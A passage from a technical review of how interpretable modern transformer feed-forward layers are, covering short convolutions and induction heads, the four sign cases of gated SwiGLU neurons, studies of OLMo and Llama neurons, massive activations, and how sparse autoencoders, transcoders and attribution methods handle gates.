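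Zhong and colleagues suspect that precise retrieval is a disadvantage in feed-forward layers. They suggest that imprecise retrieval lets unrelated facts share the same keys, so the layer can store more. If so, squared ReLU should hold less knowledge than ReLU, which is hard to reconcile with the gains that So and colleagues measured. Zhong and colleagues' hypothesis has little direct support so far, and the calculation assumes random keys, which trained models don't have.

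### Short convolutions and repeated patterns

Short convolutions have a better explanation, because researchers know of a specific task that these convolutions make easier. Suppose a text contains "Anna Keller" and later "Anna" again. "Keller" is a good prediction for the next word. Elhage and colleagues found attention heads that make such predictions by locating an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that came after it. They called these induction heads.

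An ordinary transformer needs two layers for this. The head at the second "Anna" has to attend to "Keller" because "Keller" follows the first "Anna". But in the first layer, the key for "Keller" depends only on "Keller" itself and perhaps its position, so it contains no information about the previous word. A head in the first layer therefore has to copy information about "Anna" into the residual stream at "Keller", so that a head in the second layer can match its query against it.

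A convolution on the keys removes the need for the first step. With Primer's three-token window, the key for token j is

k_j = c₀ ⊙ W_k x_j + c₁ ⊙ W_k x_(j−1) + c₂ ⊙ W_k x_(j−2)

If training sets c₁ to 1 and the other two to 0, the key for "Keller" contains only "Anna". The attention score between the current token t and token j becomes

(W_q x_t) · (W_k x_(j−1))

which can be high whenever token j follows a copy of the current token. The value still comes from token j, so the head copies "Keller", all within one layer. Because the convolution has separate weights for each channel, some channels of the key can describe the previous token while others describe the current one.

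The same reasoning suggests a use for the convolution on the queries. A query that combines tokens t and t − 1 can match a key that combines j − 1 and j − 2, so the head can detect a repeated pair of words instead of a single repeated word. This requires a window of at least three tokens, which is consistent with So and colleagues' finding that wider windows were no better. That agreement is only suggestive, because nobody predicted the result. The reasoning also doesn't explain the convolution on the values.

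Olsson, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues tested the central idea in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), using an even simpler change they called a smeared key. Each head learned one number s between 0 and 1 and replaced its keys with

s k_j + (1 − s) k_(j−1)

Transformers with at least two layers normally go through a short period early in training when induction heads form and the models suddenly become better at using earlier text. One-layer models normally don't go through this change, but with smeared keys they did, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This is stronger evidence for the theory than a loss comparison between two finished designs, because the experiment changed only the ingredient the theory identifies and produced the predicted result.

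Large models have plenty of layers for building induction heads, so this ability alone may not explain why convolutions help them. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu studied a broader form of neighbour mixing in *Physics of Language Models* (2025). His "Canon layers" add a learned weighted sum of nearby earlier tokens at several points in the block. He trained models on synthetic tasks that each isolate one skill, and found that the layers roughly doubled the number of reasoning steps models could handle. They also helped models with linear attention and models without position information. Mixing neighbouring tokens therefore seems useful for much more than copying repeated names, though we cannot tell from synthetic tasks how much each use contributes in ordinary text.

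### Comparison with hand-designed parts

GELU and layer normalization are useful comparisons because both are widely used and were designed by hand. The table applies the three tests of understanding to them and to the parts discussed above.

| Part | Can people state what it computes in a trained model? | Have they shown what causes the gain? | Can they predict when it won't help? |
|---|---|---|---|
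| Swish | Not from the theory | No | No; the predicted benefit of depth is inconsistent |
| Gate | Only in general terms, as a product of two readings | No; two accounts compete | Not reliably |
| Squared ReLU | Only as a restricted gate | No | No |
| Short convolutions | Yes, for induction | Yes, for induction in small models | Partly |
| GELU | Not from the theory | No | No |
| Layer normalization | Yes, it standardizes each token's vector | Partly | Partly |

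GELU has a more elegant derivation than Swish, but it only shows where the formula comes from and doesn't explain why GELU should improve a model. The same reasoning also leads to SiLU, so it supports both functions equally. In transformers without a gate, GELU did about as well as ReLU, so there was again little gain to explain.

Layer normalization is better understood. Its inventors, Ba, Kiros and Hinton, wanted to keep the size of signals stable during training. The formula does this, since multiplying every entry of a token's vector by ten leaves the normalized vector unchanged. Designers had used layer normalization for years before experiments changed this explanation and showed which parts were necessary. Zhang and Sennrich found in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) that models do about as well without subtracting the mean, and many language models now skip that step.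 *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaced the whole operation with a scaled tanh curve and got similar results.

Parts found by search are not consistently harder to explain than parts people designed. Swish and GELU are about equally poorly understood, and researchers still disagree about the gate, which people designed. Of the parts in Primer and SwiGLU, short convolutions have the clearest explanation, although a search chose their position in Primer. They let a model perform a known computation in fewer layers, so researchers could test the explanation by looking for that computation.

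## What studies of neurons in trained gated models found

Theories of gating mostly address why gated models train well, not what their neurons do after training. Researchers have studied the neurons by inspecting the weights and activations of released models such as Llama, Gemma and OLMo. Their results are the most direct evidence that newer feed-forward layers are harder to interpret, but most of the added difficulty comes from the gate, which people designed rather than found by automated search.

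### Four cases in one neuron

A gated neuron takes two readings, and each can be positive or negative. Consider a neuron whose gate reading is either 2 or −1 and whose in reading is either 4 or −4. Swish turns the gate reading into 1.762 or −0.269, and multiplying by the in reading gives four different activations. Other gated layers give different results for the same readings:

| Gate reading | In reading | SwiGLU | GeGLU | ReGLU | No activation function |
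|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7.05 | 7.82 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | −4 | −7.05 | −7.82 | −8 | −8 |
| −1 | 4 | −1.08 | −0.63 | 0 | −4 |
| −1 | −4 | 1.08 | 0.63 | 0 | 4 |

Suppose a SwiGLU neuron's out vector makes the word "again" more likely. When the gate reading is 2, a linear reading of 4 strongly promotes "again", and a linear reading of −4 suppresses it just as strongly. When the gate reading is −1, a linear reading of 4 suppresses "again" a little, and a linear reading of −4 promotes it a little.

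A list of the passages that most strongly activate an ungated ReLU neuron can describe it, at least in principle, because a negative reading produces no output. For the SwiGLU neuron, the list would contain only passages where both readings are positive. A researcher would need a second list, of the passages with the most negative activations, to notice that the neuron also suppresses "again".

Even the two lists together would miss the cases where the gate reading is negative. Swish never falls below about −0.28, so in these cases an activation of 7.05 would require an in reading of about −25 or lower. Such passages would rarely rank among the strongest, however common they were.

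The gate produces the strong negative activations, which appear in every column of the table. The weak cases require an activation function that goes below zero. ReLU never does, so a ReGLU neuron has only two cases. GELU dips less far below zero than Swish, but GeGLU neurons still have all four cases, as do gated neurons with no activation function. People could therefore have built neurons with this complication without automated search. A designer who wanted simpler neurons could choose ReGLU and accept the slightly higher loss that Shazeer measured.

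### What counts as a neuron's activation

Researchers disagree about which number to call a gated neuron's activation, because they can choose either of its two readings or their product. Liu and colleagues, who looked for neurons that track correct answers, use the product. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, use only the gate reading after Swish. They trained language models to report this number for the models' own neurons, and chose it because it varies continuously and represents how active a neuron is.

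For the neuron in the table, the gate value is 1.762 whether the in reading is 4 or −4. A model that reported the gate value perfectly would still not show whether the neuron was promoting "again" or suppressing it. Whether a neuron counts as active can also depend on the definition, since an in reading of zero makes the product zero whatever the gate value is. *Prox*, a paper on speeding up models by skipping unimportant neurons, avoids the ambiguity by giving the in reading, the gate value and the product separate names.

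Two papers can correctly report different activations for the same neuron in a gated model on the same text, because researchers can measure the neuron at different points. The problem is milder in ungated models, where a researcher can record a neuron's value before or after the activation function. With ReLU, the two values are equal whenever the neuron is active.

### What neurons read and what they write

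Researchers can also compare a neuron's weights with one another, which requires no text and can be done for every neuron in a model. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) did this for 12 models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. For each neuron, the paper computed the cosine similarity between each pair of its gate, in and out weight vectors. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular and −1 that they point in opposite directions.

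Reversing the signs of both the in and out weights doesn't change what a neuron does, because the two minus signs cancel. The sign of the similarity between in and out weights is therefore meaningful, but the sign for gate and out weights is arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze count a similarity as clear if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5, which gives six classes. The shares in the table are calculated from their counts for the 352,256 neurons of OLMo-7B, an open model whose training text is public.

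| Class | Out and in weights | Out and gate weights | What the neuron does | Share in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Aligned | Strengthens a direction it reads | 0.07% |
| Depletion | Opposite | Aligned | Weakens a direction it reads | 0.24% |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | Unrelated | Strengthens the in direction when the gate is open | 34.7% |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Unrelated | Weakens the in direction when the gate is open | 3.5% |
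| Proportional change | Unrelated | Aligned | Changes the gate direction by an amount that depends on the in reading | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | Writes a direction it does not read | 54.6% |

These similarities are far too large to be accidental. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the size of OLMo-7B's residual stream, typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so a cosine of 0.5 is about 32 times the typical value.

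In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons write to a direction they also read, and the share reaches up to 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons are in the conditional enrichment class. Gerstner and Schütze illustrate the class with a neuron whose in and out weights represent the word "review" and whose gate weights represent the expectation of a verb. When a verb is expected, the neuron makes "review" more likely if the residual stream already points towards that word, and less likely if the stream points away from it.

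The balance between strengthening and weakening changes with depth. In all 12 models, the median similarity between in and out weights is positive in earlier layers and negative in the last ones. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier neurons add related ideas, such as Dublin when the text mentions Ireland, and that the late ones remove information that isn't needed to predict the next token. They had not yet tested this by switching neurons off.

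Earlier work on ungated models had found weakening neurons in different layers. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) found neurons with opposed in and out weights mostly in the earlier layers of GPT-2, which uses GELU. Voita and colleagues (2024) found early neurons in OPT, a ReLU model, that detect a particular token and then suppress it, but the study did not compare the neurons' in and out weights. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models have a quite different internal structure from older ones.

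The difference may be real, but the gate is only one possible cause. GPT-2 and OPT also differ from the newer models in their training text and other parts of their design. A fair test would compare gated and ungated versions of one model, trained on the same text. Swish is probably not the cause, because the two Gemma models in the study use GeGLU and show the same overall change with depth as the ten SwiGLU models.

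### Two readings of one concept

In most neurons, the gate and in weights are close to perpendicular. Gerstner and Schütze found that many of these neurons still use both to detect the same concept, which they call "double checking". For example, in two dimensions, gate weights of (1, 0) and in weights of (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of about 0.71 with the vector (1, 1). If (1, 1) represents a concept, its presence makes both readings positive.

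A neuron is more selective when its two weight vectors are perpendicular than when they are identical. If both vectors were (1, 0), both readings would be positive whenever the input's first number was positive, which is true of half of all directions. If the vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 1), both of the input's numbers would have to be positive, which is true of a quarter. Gerstner and Schütze think this added selectivity may explain why conditional neurons are so much more common than unconditional ones.

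However, a neuron that double-checks can still have a large negative activation when one check fails. For the input (3, −2), the gate value is 2.86 and the in reading is −2, so the activation is about −5.7 and the neuron writes strongly in the direction opposite its out vector. For (−1, −2), both checks fail, but the dip in Swish produces a weak positive activation of 0.54. Double-checking makes strong positive activations more precise, but it also adds other behaviours to interpret.

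In neuron 4180 in layer 29 of OLMo-7B, for example, the gate and in weights have a cosine of −0.03, but both resemble words such as "here", and the out vector promotes "there". In Gerstner and Schütze's text sample, the neuron activated most strongly at the end of "here or", where the next word was "there".

They are cautious about such examples. Their six main case studies are all in the last few layers, and they chose neurons they expected to be interpretable. Neurons in earlier layers, or neurons that respond to several unrelated things, may be harder to describe. Double checking also suggests that the classes may be misleading. If perpendicular vectors can represent the same concept, a neuron classed in the table as writing an unrelated direction may still write something closely related in meaning.

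### The "again" neuron

In some neurons, the negative activations are the informative ones. The out vector of neuron 10972 in layer 30 of OLMo-7B suppresses the word "when", so a negative activation promotes it. The neuron's activations ranged from −6.14 to 2.67. It activates negatively when the residual stream points towards words about time but not towards "when". Many of the largest negative activations came on the word "at", in places that called for "at once", so a list of top positive examples would miss this neuron's clearest behaviour.

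In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built a tool that makes such cases visible by treating the four sign combinations separately. They ran OLMo-7B on 45,734 texts totaling about 20 million tokens. For every neuron, they counted how often each combination occurred and recorded its 16 most extreme examples. The run took about five days on one graphics processor and covered all the model's neurons, though the website shows only a few of them.

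Gerstner and Schütze's main example is neuron 9634 in the last layer. Its *out* vector points towards "again", while its *gate* and *in* weights both point away from it. The *gate* and *in* weights have a cosine similarity of about 0.72, so Gerstner and Schütze expected the two readings to usually have the same sign, which would make the activation positive. Instead, the *gate* reading was positive and the *in* reading was negative in 67.7% of cases.

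In those cases the activation is negative, so the neuron suppresses "again". The strongest negative activations, down to −5.12, usually came before adverbs such as "meanwhile", "instead" and "later". In their earlier paper, Gerstner and Schütze suggested that the neuron might stop "again" from competing with these somewhat similar words. Where both readings were positive, activations reached 3.48, but the examples showed no obvious pattern. The strongest came on the word "door", and the next strongest on the end of "volcanoes".

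The examples that clearly involved "again" were among the 17.34% of cases where both readings were negative. A typical one is the word "once", which "again" often follows. The residual stream already leans towards "again" there, and the gate and in weights point away from it, so both readings are negative. Swish turns the gate reading into a small negative number, and multiplying that by the negative in reading gives a small positive activation. The neuron therefore strengthens a prediction already present in the residual stream.

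No activation of this kind exceeded 1.58, less than half the size of the strongest activations with two positive readings. A tool that ranked all positive activations would have listed "door" and "volcanoes" but not "once". Because the dip is so shallow, even an activation of 1.58 requires an in reading of −5.7 or lower, so an effect that is small for the neuron overall can still involve a strong reading.

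With ReLU on the gate, the neuron would contribute nothing after "once", so the behaviour depends entirely on Swish's negative values. Gerstner and Schütze say that earlier work often treated GELU and Swish as essentially the same as ReLU, and they believe their 2025 paper was the first to show that these negative values can play an important role in a transformer.

A single neuron cannot show how common this is. Gerstner and Schütze originally picked this one because its out vector corresponds unusually clearly to particular words, and the "again" examples are only the strongest of the cases with two negative readings. They also did not test whether removing the neuron's weak positive activations makes the model worse at predicting "again".

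### Whether models depend on the dip

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax*. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, they set the negative gate readings of selected neurons to zero and left the positive readings unchanged. Since Swish of zero is zero, a neuron contributes nothing where its negative reading would have produced a weak effect.

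The researchers chose the neurons whose readings on ordinary text differed most from a bell curve. They call these "Wasserstein neurons", after the statistical distance they used to measure the difference. These neurons tend to give very different readings for similar inputs.

Altering 2% of the neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity of Llama and Mistral, and altering 5% doubled Qwen's. Altering randomly chosen neurons had much less effect. When the researchers instead chose the neurons closest to a bell curve, they had to alter about 50% of Mistral's, 35% of Llama's and 20% of Qwen's to do as much damage as altering 1% of the Wasserstein neurons.

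The damage was greatest in grammar. Kong and colleagues tested whether the models assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs where only one was grammatical. Altering 1% of Wasserstein neurons made all three models much worse at this, while altering the comparison neurons caused little change, even when perplexity rose by the same total amount. In Llama, the additional errors fell mainly on words such as determiners and auxiliary verbs, and early layers mattered most.

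The dip can let a neuron tell words apart. One neuron in Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU without a gate, gives very different readings for "for" and "the". Both readings were negative in eight of the ten token pairs that this neuron separated most widely. For illustration, GELU turns a reading of −1 into −0.159 and a reading of −3 into −0.004, while ReLU would turn both into zero.

Kong and colleagues found no comparable structure among negative readings in OPT, the ReLU model. This and the Pythia results suggest that networks learn to use the dip when the curve has one, whether or not the layer has a gate. The effect is therefore not specific to Swish, the function that the search ranked first, because models with GELU show it too. A gate makes the effect harder to follow, since the in reading can enlarge the small value or reverse its sign.

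An interpretation of a trained Llama model that treats negative gate readings as inactive would leave out something the model uses for grammar. As with the MemGLU experiment, this doesn't mean that every model needs the dip, since OPT learned grammar without one.

### Evidence that gated neurons are still usable

Neurons in gated models can still be interpreted, though with more difficulty. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split the weights of single neurons into parts that people can describe. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, which uses SwiGLU, and Gemma-2-2B, which uses GeGLU.

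Their method, called ROTATE, starts by comparing a neuron's weight vector with every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score. If the vector represents one clear concept, a few tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should be near zero. Kurtosis measures this:

kurtosis = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴

Scores that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. If five of 10,000 tokens score 1, five score −1 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is 1,000. In Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, neurons that other researchers had linked to single concepts typically had a higher kurtosis than at least 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers.

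ROTATE then looks for a vector v that is close to the neuron's original weights w but has a higher kurtosis. It turns w to a new direction and adjusts that direction to minimise

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's scores) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The kurtosis term rewards a clear concept, the cosine term penalizes moving too far from the actual neuron, and λ sets the balance between them. After finding a vector, the program ignores the tokens that stood out most and searches again. Avrahamy and colleagues repeated this 50 times for each weight vector and had a language model describe every part.

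To test a description of the gate weights, they had a language model write examples that fitted the description and examples that did not. A description passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the ones that fitted. They applied the test to 100 random neurons in each of four layers and compared ROTATE with descriptions based on sparse autoencoders:

| Model and layer | ROTATE | Better of two autoencoder methods | Random baseline |
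|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% |

The neurons were a random sample, so this is stronger evidence than a set of hand-picked cases. The autoencoders are a somewhat weak comparison because other researchers had trained them to describe the residual stream rather than neuron weights.

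Avrahamy and colleagues also combined the descriptions of a neuron's parts into a single description of the neuron. In direct comparisons, these combined descriptions won two to three times as often as the automated descriptions from Choi and colleagues (2024), which are based on the passages that activate a neuron most strongly. This fits the worked example, where the strongest passages covered only one of four cases, though a weight-based description could also do better for other reasons.

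Between 29% and 54% of the descriptions failed the test, and a neuron that needs dozens of descriptions is hardly simple. The experiments treat the gate and out weights separately and leave out the in weights, so they do not show when a neuron adds its out vector and when it subtracts it. Avrahamy and colleagues chose the gate weights partly because gate activations are mostly positive, which simplifies the analysis. The experiments also lack an ungated model for comparison, so the scores do not show how much the gate reduces readability.

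A neuron can be useful even when nobody can describe its role. For example, Liu and colleagues found neurons that track correct answers, some usually most active on the correct option and others least active. They calculate that someone guessing on 1,000 questions with eight options each would have a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁷⁶ of getting 35.1% right, so accuracy at that level is not luck. However, the signal is only useful for comparing options within a question. One neuron's activations for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily across different questions, so no fixed threshold could separate true statements from false ones.

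Neurons are also practical to study because researchers can measure and overwrite them exactly. Tang and colleagues did this and found that models trained in the ordinary way to report their gate values often did not read those values at all. The reports matched natural values well, but when the researchers substituted other values in later layers, the reports mostly did not change to match. The models had apparently inferred the numbers from the surrounding text. Including substituted values in training largely fixed this.

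Single neurons may also be suitable units for tracing how a model reaches an answer. Tang and colleagues cite a finding by Arora and colleagues (2026) that circuits are sparse in the neuron basis, so a small share of the neurons can account for a behaviour. In *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, Knittel and Pfister (2026) look for sparse connections between neurons in different layers and present their method as a practical tool for analysing circuits. If few neurons matter for a behaviour, a researcher has to work through the four sign cases only for those neurons.

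### Very large activations

Multiplying two readings also allows gated neurons to produce extremely large numbers. If the gate and in weights are identical, both readings are the same number g, and the activation is

Swish(g) × g = g² sigmoid(g)

For large positive g, the output is almost g². When g is 10, the output is about 100, and when g is 50, it is 2,500, whereas an ungated Swish neuron would output 10 and 50. For large negative g, the output is close to zero. A SwiGLU neuron with aligned weights therefore behaves much like a squared ReLU neuron.

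Training can push the weights towards this arrangement. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) credits Fishman and colleagues (2024) with finding that long training with weight decay aligns the gate and in weights. Weight decay is a standard technique that keeps shrinking the weights, which in effect penalizes the sum of their squares.

A calculation suggests why this would favour alignment. Suppose a neuron needs an activation of about 100 for an input vector of length 1. If both weight vectors point along the input, each needs a length of 10, and their squares sum to 200. If they are perpendicular and the input lies halfway between them, each needs a length of about 14.1, and their squares sum to 400, twice as much.

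*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics* found that the cosine between gate and in weights rose steadily during training, while Gerstner and Schütze found these weights nearly perpendicular in most neurons of finished models. Both can be right, because the average can rise while most neurons stay close to perpendicular, and a few strongly aligned neurons are enough to produce extreme values. Those aligned neurons would be exceptions to double checking, since their two readings are nearly the same.

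Engineers noticed the problem when they tried to train models with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, which take less computation but cover a narrow range. If one activation is thousands of times larger than the others, a format with enough range for it leaves little precision for the rest. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) reports that a rescaled version of SwiGLU, called Smooth-SwiGLU, stabilized 8-bit training runs that had previously failed. It also reports that gated layers in general amplify extreme values, so replacing Swish with GELU would probably not solve the problem. *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the product in SwiGLU amplifies spikes just before the out weights.

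Large neuron activations can then create "massive activations" in the residual stream, where a few coordinates have values 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size, usually at the first token of a text. Massive activations tend to accompany "attention sinks", tokens that receive a lot of attention despite carrying little meaning. A neuron that contributes to massive activations would probably have first tokens at the top of its list of examples, even if it also did other things.

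*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces massive activations to particular feed-forward layers. When one channel has a sufficiently extreme value, the layer's output approaches a quadratic function of its input that combines only a few out vectors. Those vectors already have their weight concentrated in the coordinates where the massive activations appear. The formula for gated neurons generally makes them hard to interpret, but it makes this behaviour easier to explain because the activation function almost drops out of it at extreme values.

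Massive activations do not require SwiGLU, however. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) also traced them to SwiGLU layers, but still found them in models trained with an ungated GELU layer, a single linear layer or only attention. The large values arose in a single step with SwiGLU and GELU, but built up gradually over several layers in the other designs.

*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found massive activations of around 3,000 in specific coordinates in Llama and in two older models without gates, GPT-2 and Pythia. So although massive activations start in a SwiGLU layer in some trained models, models without one can produce them another way.

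Limiting the size of the readings did not remove the pattern either. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) trained two models of 393 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens, one with ordinary SwiGLU and one with smooth caps on both readings. The capped neuron computes

4 tanh(g/4) × sigmoid(g) × 25 tanh(u/25)

where g is the gate reading and u the in reading. Its activation can never exceed 100. With both readings at 50 it is about 96, compared with 2,500 for SwiGLU. The capped model still had the same organization of large values around its attention layers, and its quality was no better. The result comes from a single random seed, but it agrees with the retraining experiments in suggesting that something other than the gate's growth drives the pattern.

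Changing the training objective had a larger effect. In *TWEO*, Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue that extreme values result from collinear weights, not from the training text. They added a term to the loss that penalizes such values, which reduced the largest ones from more than 10,000 to less than 20 without changing the architecture. Models trained this way in 8-bit precision performed about as well as those trained in the usual 16-bit precision. Liang and colleagues wanted to make training cheaper, but the same loss term would let researchers test whether removing extreme values while keeping the gate makes neurons easier to interpret.

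## How sparse models, attribution and circuit tracing work on these designs

Much interpretability research studies whole layers or learned features instead of single neurons, so it can often avoid the four sign cases of a gated neuron. How much the gate matters depends on the assumptions a method requires about the feed-forward layer. Activation patching and sparse autoencoders on the residual stream require none about how the layer works internally. A transcoder replaces the layer with a simpler one. Attribution methods, which divide an output among its inputs, have to go through the gate, and researchers needed a special rule for that.

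### Methods that don't depend on the layer's design

Activation patching works the same way on gated and ungated models, because the researcher overwrites a value and then runs the rest of the network as usual. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Patching every neuron of OLMo-7B separately on one prompt would take 352,256 runs of the model.

The gate complicates patching only if a researcher patches a neuron's two readings separately. For example, a SwiGLU neuron with a gate reading of 2 and an in reading of 3 has an activation of 5.28. If the readings on a second prompt are −1 and −4, copying only the gate reading lowers the activation by 6.09, and copying only the in reading lowers it by 12.33. Copying both lowers it by 4.21, rather than the 18.42 expected from adding the separate effects, because two negative factors give a positive product. Patching the neuron's activation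 or the whole layer's output avoids the problem.

Researchers can train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of a gated model in the usual way, since the stream is still a sum of vectors. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 sparse models on Llama-3.1-8B, which uses SwiGLU. For each of the 32 layers, they trained autoencoders on the residual stream, the attention output and the feed-forward output, and a transcoder for the feed-forward layer, each in two sizes, with about 32,000 and 128,000 features. About 50 features were active for each token.

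When He and colleagues replaced the residual stream at layer 15 with the larger autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's loss rose by 0.162. This multiplies perplexity by e^0.162, or about 1.18, so the reconstruction loses information the model uses. Loss rose by only 0.090 in the chat version of the model, tested on chat conversations, though they warn that chat tasks may tolerate errors better.

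They also had GPT-4o describe 768 residual-stream features from the 20 passages that activated each one most strongly. People then checked some of the features and found no pattern in about 10%. Judging a feature by its strongest passages is less risky than judging a gated neuron that way, because a feature's activation is never negative and so has no opposite effect to miss. This method can still miss what a feature does when weakly active, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

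### Copying a gated layer with a transcoder

A transcoder has a harder task than an autoencoder on the residual stream, because its ungated ReLU features have to imitate a product. Suppose a gated neuron with no activation function multiplies two readings, p and q. A single ReLU unit that computes max(0, p + q − 1) is a perfect copy as long as each reading is either 0 or 1, but not otherwise:

| p | q | Gated neuron, p × q | ReLU copy, max(0, p + q − 1) |
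|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 |

If the readings represent concepts that are either present or absent, the transcoder can replace the gate with one feature that detects when both are present. If the strength of the concepts matters, the transcoder needs several features to approximate one product, and a researcher may mistake these features for different things the layer does.

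McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained autoencoders and "skip-transcoders" for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. A skip-transcoder has an additional matrix that connects its input directly to its output:

T(x) = W_dec z + W_skip x + b_dec

This should help with gated layers whenever a gate reading stays nearly constant. For example, when the gate reading is near 2, a SwiGLU neuron multiplies its in reading by about 1.76, and a matrix can do that multiplication without using any features. McDougall and colleagues also trained models that span several layers, so that researchers can trace circuits through them. On its *Gemma Scope* page, Google DeepMind suggests using the transcoders to diagnose jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

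Researchers have therefore been able to build such tools for fairly large models despite the gates, but the gates may still make the tools less accurate. He and colleagues found that their residual-stream autoencoders generally did better than sparse models at the other three positions, including transcoders. The transcoders may have done worse partly because they have to imitate the gate. But the autoencoders trained on attention and feed-forward outputs also did worse, and they have no gate to imitate. He and colleagues suspect that the model spreads some features over several layers, so that any one layer's output contains only a small fraction of each.

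### Are the errors larger than on ungated models?

*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct comparison. It applies the same methods to Pythia-2.8B, which is ungated, and to Gemma-7B, which uses GeGLU. The gate in the title is part of the autoencoder and only switches each feature on or off, so it cannot reverse a sign.

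With the same number of active features, the new autoencoder reconstructed activations better than the standard one on both the ungated Pythia-2.8B and the gated Gemma-7B. Raters judged 150 features from Pythia and 192 from Gemma, and in all but one batch they did not know which autoencoder each feature came from. They found no clear difference between the two autoencoders on either model. The study was not designed to measure the effect of the language model's gate, and Gemma-7B is also much larger than Pythia-2.8B and was trained on different text.

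The usual measure of error makes comparisons between models harder still. Researchers often report the "loss recovered", which compares the damage done by a reconstruction with the damage done by deleting the same vector:

loss recovered = 1 − (increase with the reconstruction) / (increase with the vector set to zero)

A reconstruction that adds 0.162 to the loss scores 98.4% in a model where deleting the vector adds 10, but 83.8% where deleting it adds 1. A higher score may therefore mean only that the model depends more on that vector.

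Sparse autoencoders also make errors that matter on ungated models. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) traced how the small ungated model Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. They used autoencoder features and kept whatever the autoencoders failed to reconstruct as separate error terms. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely damaged the model's performance, while removing those of the attention and feed-forward layers did less harm. None of these results shows that errors are generally larger on gated models than on GPT-2 or Pythia. Testing that fairly would require matched models, as it would for single neurons.

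### Whether a transcoder explains the gate or hides it

Even if a transcoder copies a gated layer almost perfectly, a sceptic could object that researchers have only replaced the part they didn't understand. Transcoders are attractive for circuit tracing because, as Dunefsky and colleagues showed, the connection between two features depends only on fixed weights. In the gated layer itself, connections vary with the gate reading. If an earlier feature raises a neuron's in reading by 1, the neuron's activation rises by 1.76 when its gate reading is 2, stays the same when the gate reading is 0, and falls by 0.27 when it is −1. The transcoder's connections are therefore fixed by design, and their being fixed is not a discovery about the gated layer.

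The objection is sound against anyone who claims to have found the layer's own mechanism, but many uses of circuit tracing don't need that claim. A researcher may only want to know which idea in the prompt led to which part of the answer. Researchers can also keep the transcoder's error e(x) in the calculation:

FFN(x) = T(x) + e(x)

The error term keeps whatever the transcoder misses about the gate in the sum, so a large error term is a sign that the circuit is incomplete. Researchers can also check a traced circuit by patching its features in the original model, which still has its gates. If the model's answer changes as expected from the circuit, the features have a causal role, however the layer computes them.

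Such checks cover only the prompts a researcher tries, and the gate may behave differently on others. A more demanding test would compare prompts on which a neuron's "in" reading is similar but its gate reading differs, and see whether the transcoder still predicts the layer's output. A transcoder that passed would have captured what the gate contributes to the output, but not how the gate does it.

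There are also doubts about sparse models in general, though these are not evidence that the tools work worse on gated layers. Gerstner and Schütze cite several recent studies in which sparse autoencoders did not always do better than simpler methods. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* notes that the team has given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority, even though it was releasing a new set of them.

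### Attribution through a product

Attribution methods give each input a share of the credit for an output. The simplest multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to it. In a linear function without a constant term, the shares add up to the output. For the SwiGLU neuron with a gate reading of 2 and an in reading of 3, they don't:

share of the in reading: 1.762 × 3 ≈ 5.28

share of the gate reading: (1.091 × 3) × 2 ≈ 6.54

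Swish's value at 2 is 1.762, and its slope there is 1.091. The shares add up to 11.83, although the output is 5.28. Most of the excess comes from the multiplication, because each reading gets credit for roughly the whole product. The rest comes from Swish's curvature. With no activation function on the gate, the output would be 6 and the shares would total 12.

Squared ReLU has the same problem even though it has no gate. For an input of 2, the output and the slope are both 4, so multiplying the input by the slope gives the input a share of 8, twice the output. An ordinary ReLU neuron does not overcount, and an ungated Swish neuron with an input of 2 overcounts by only 24%.

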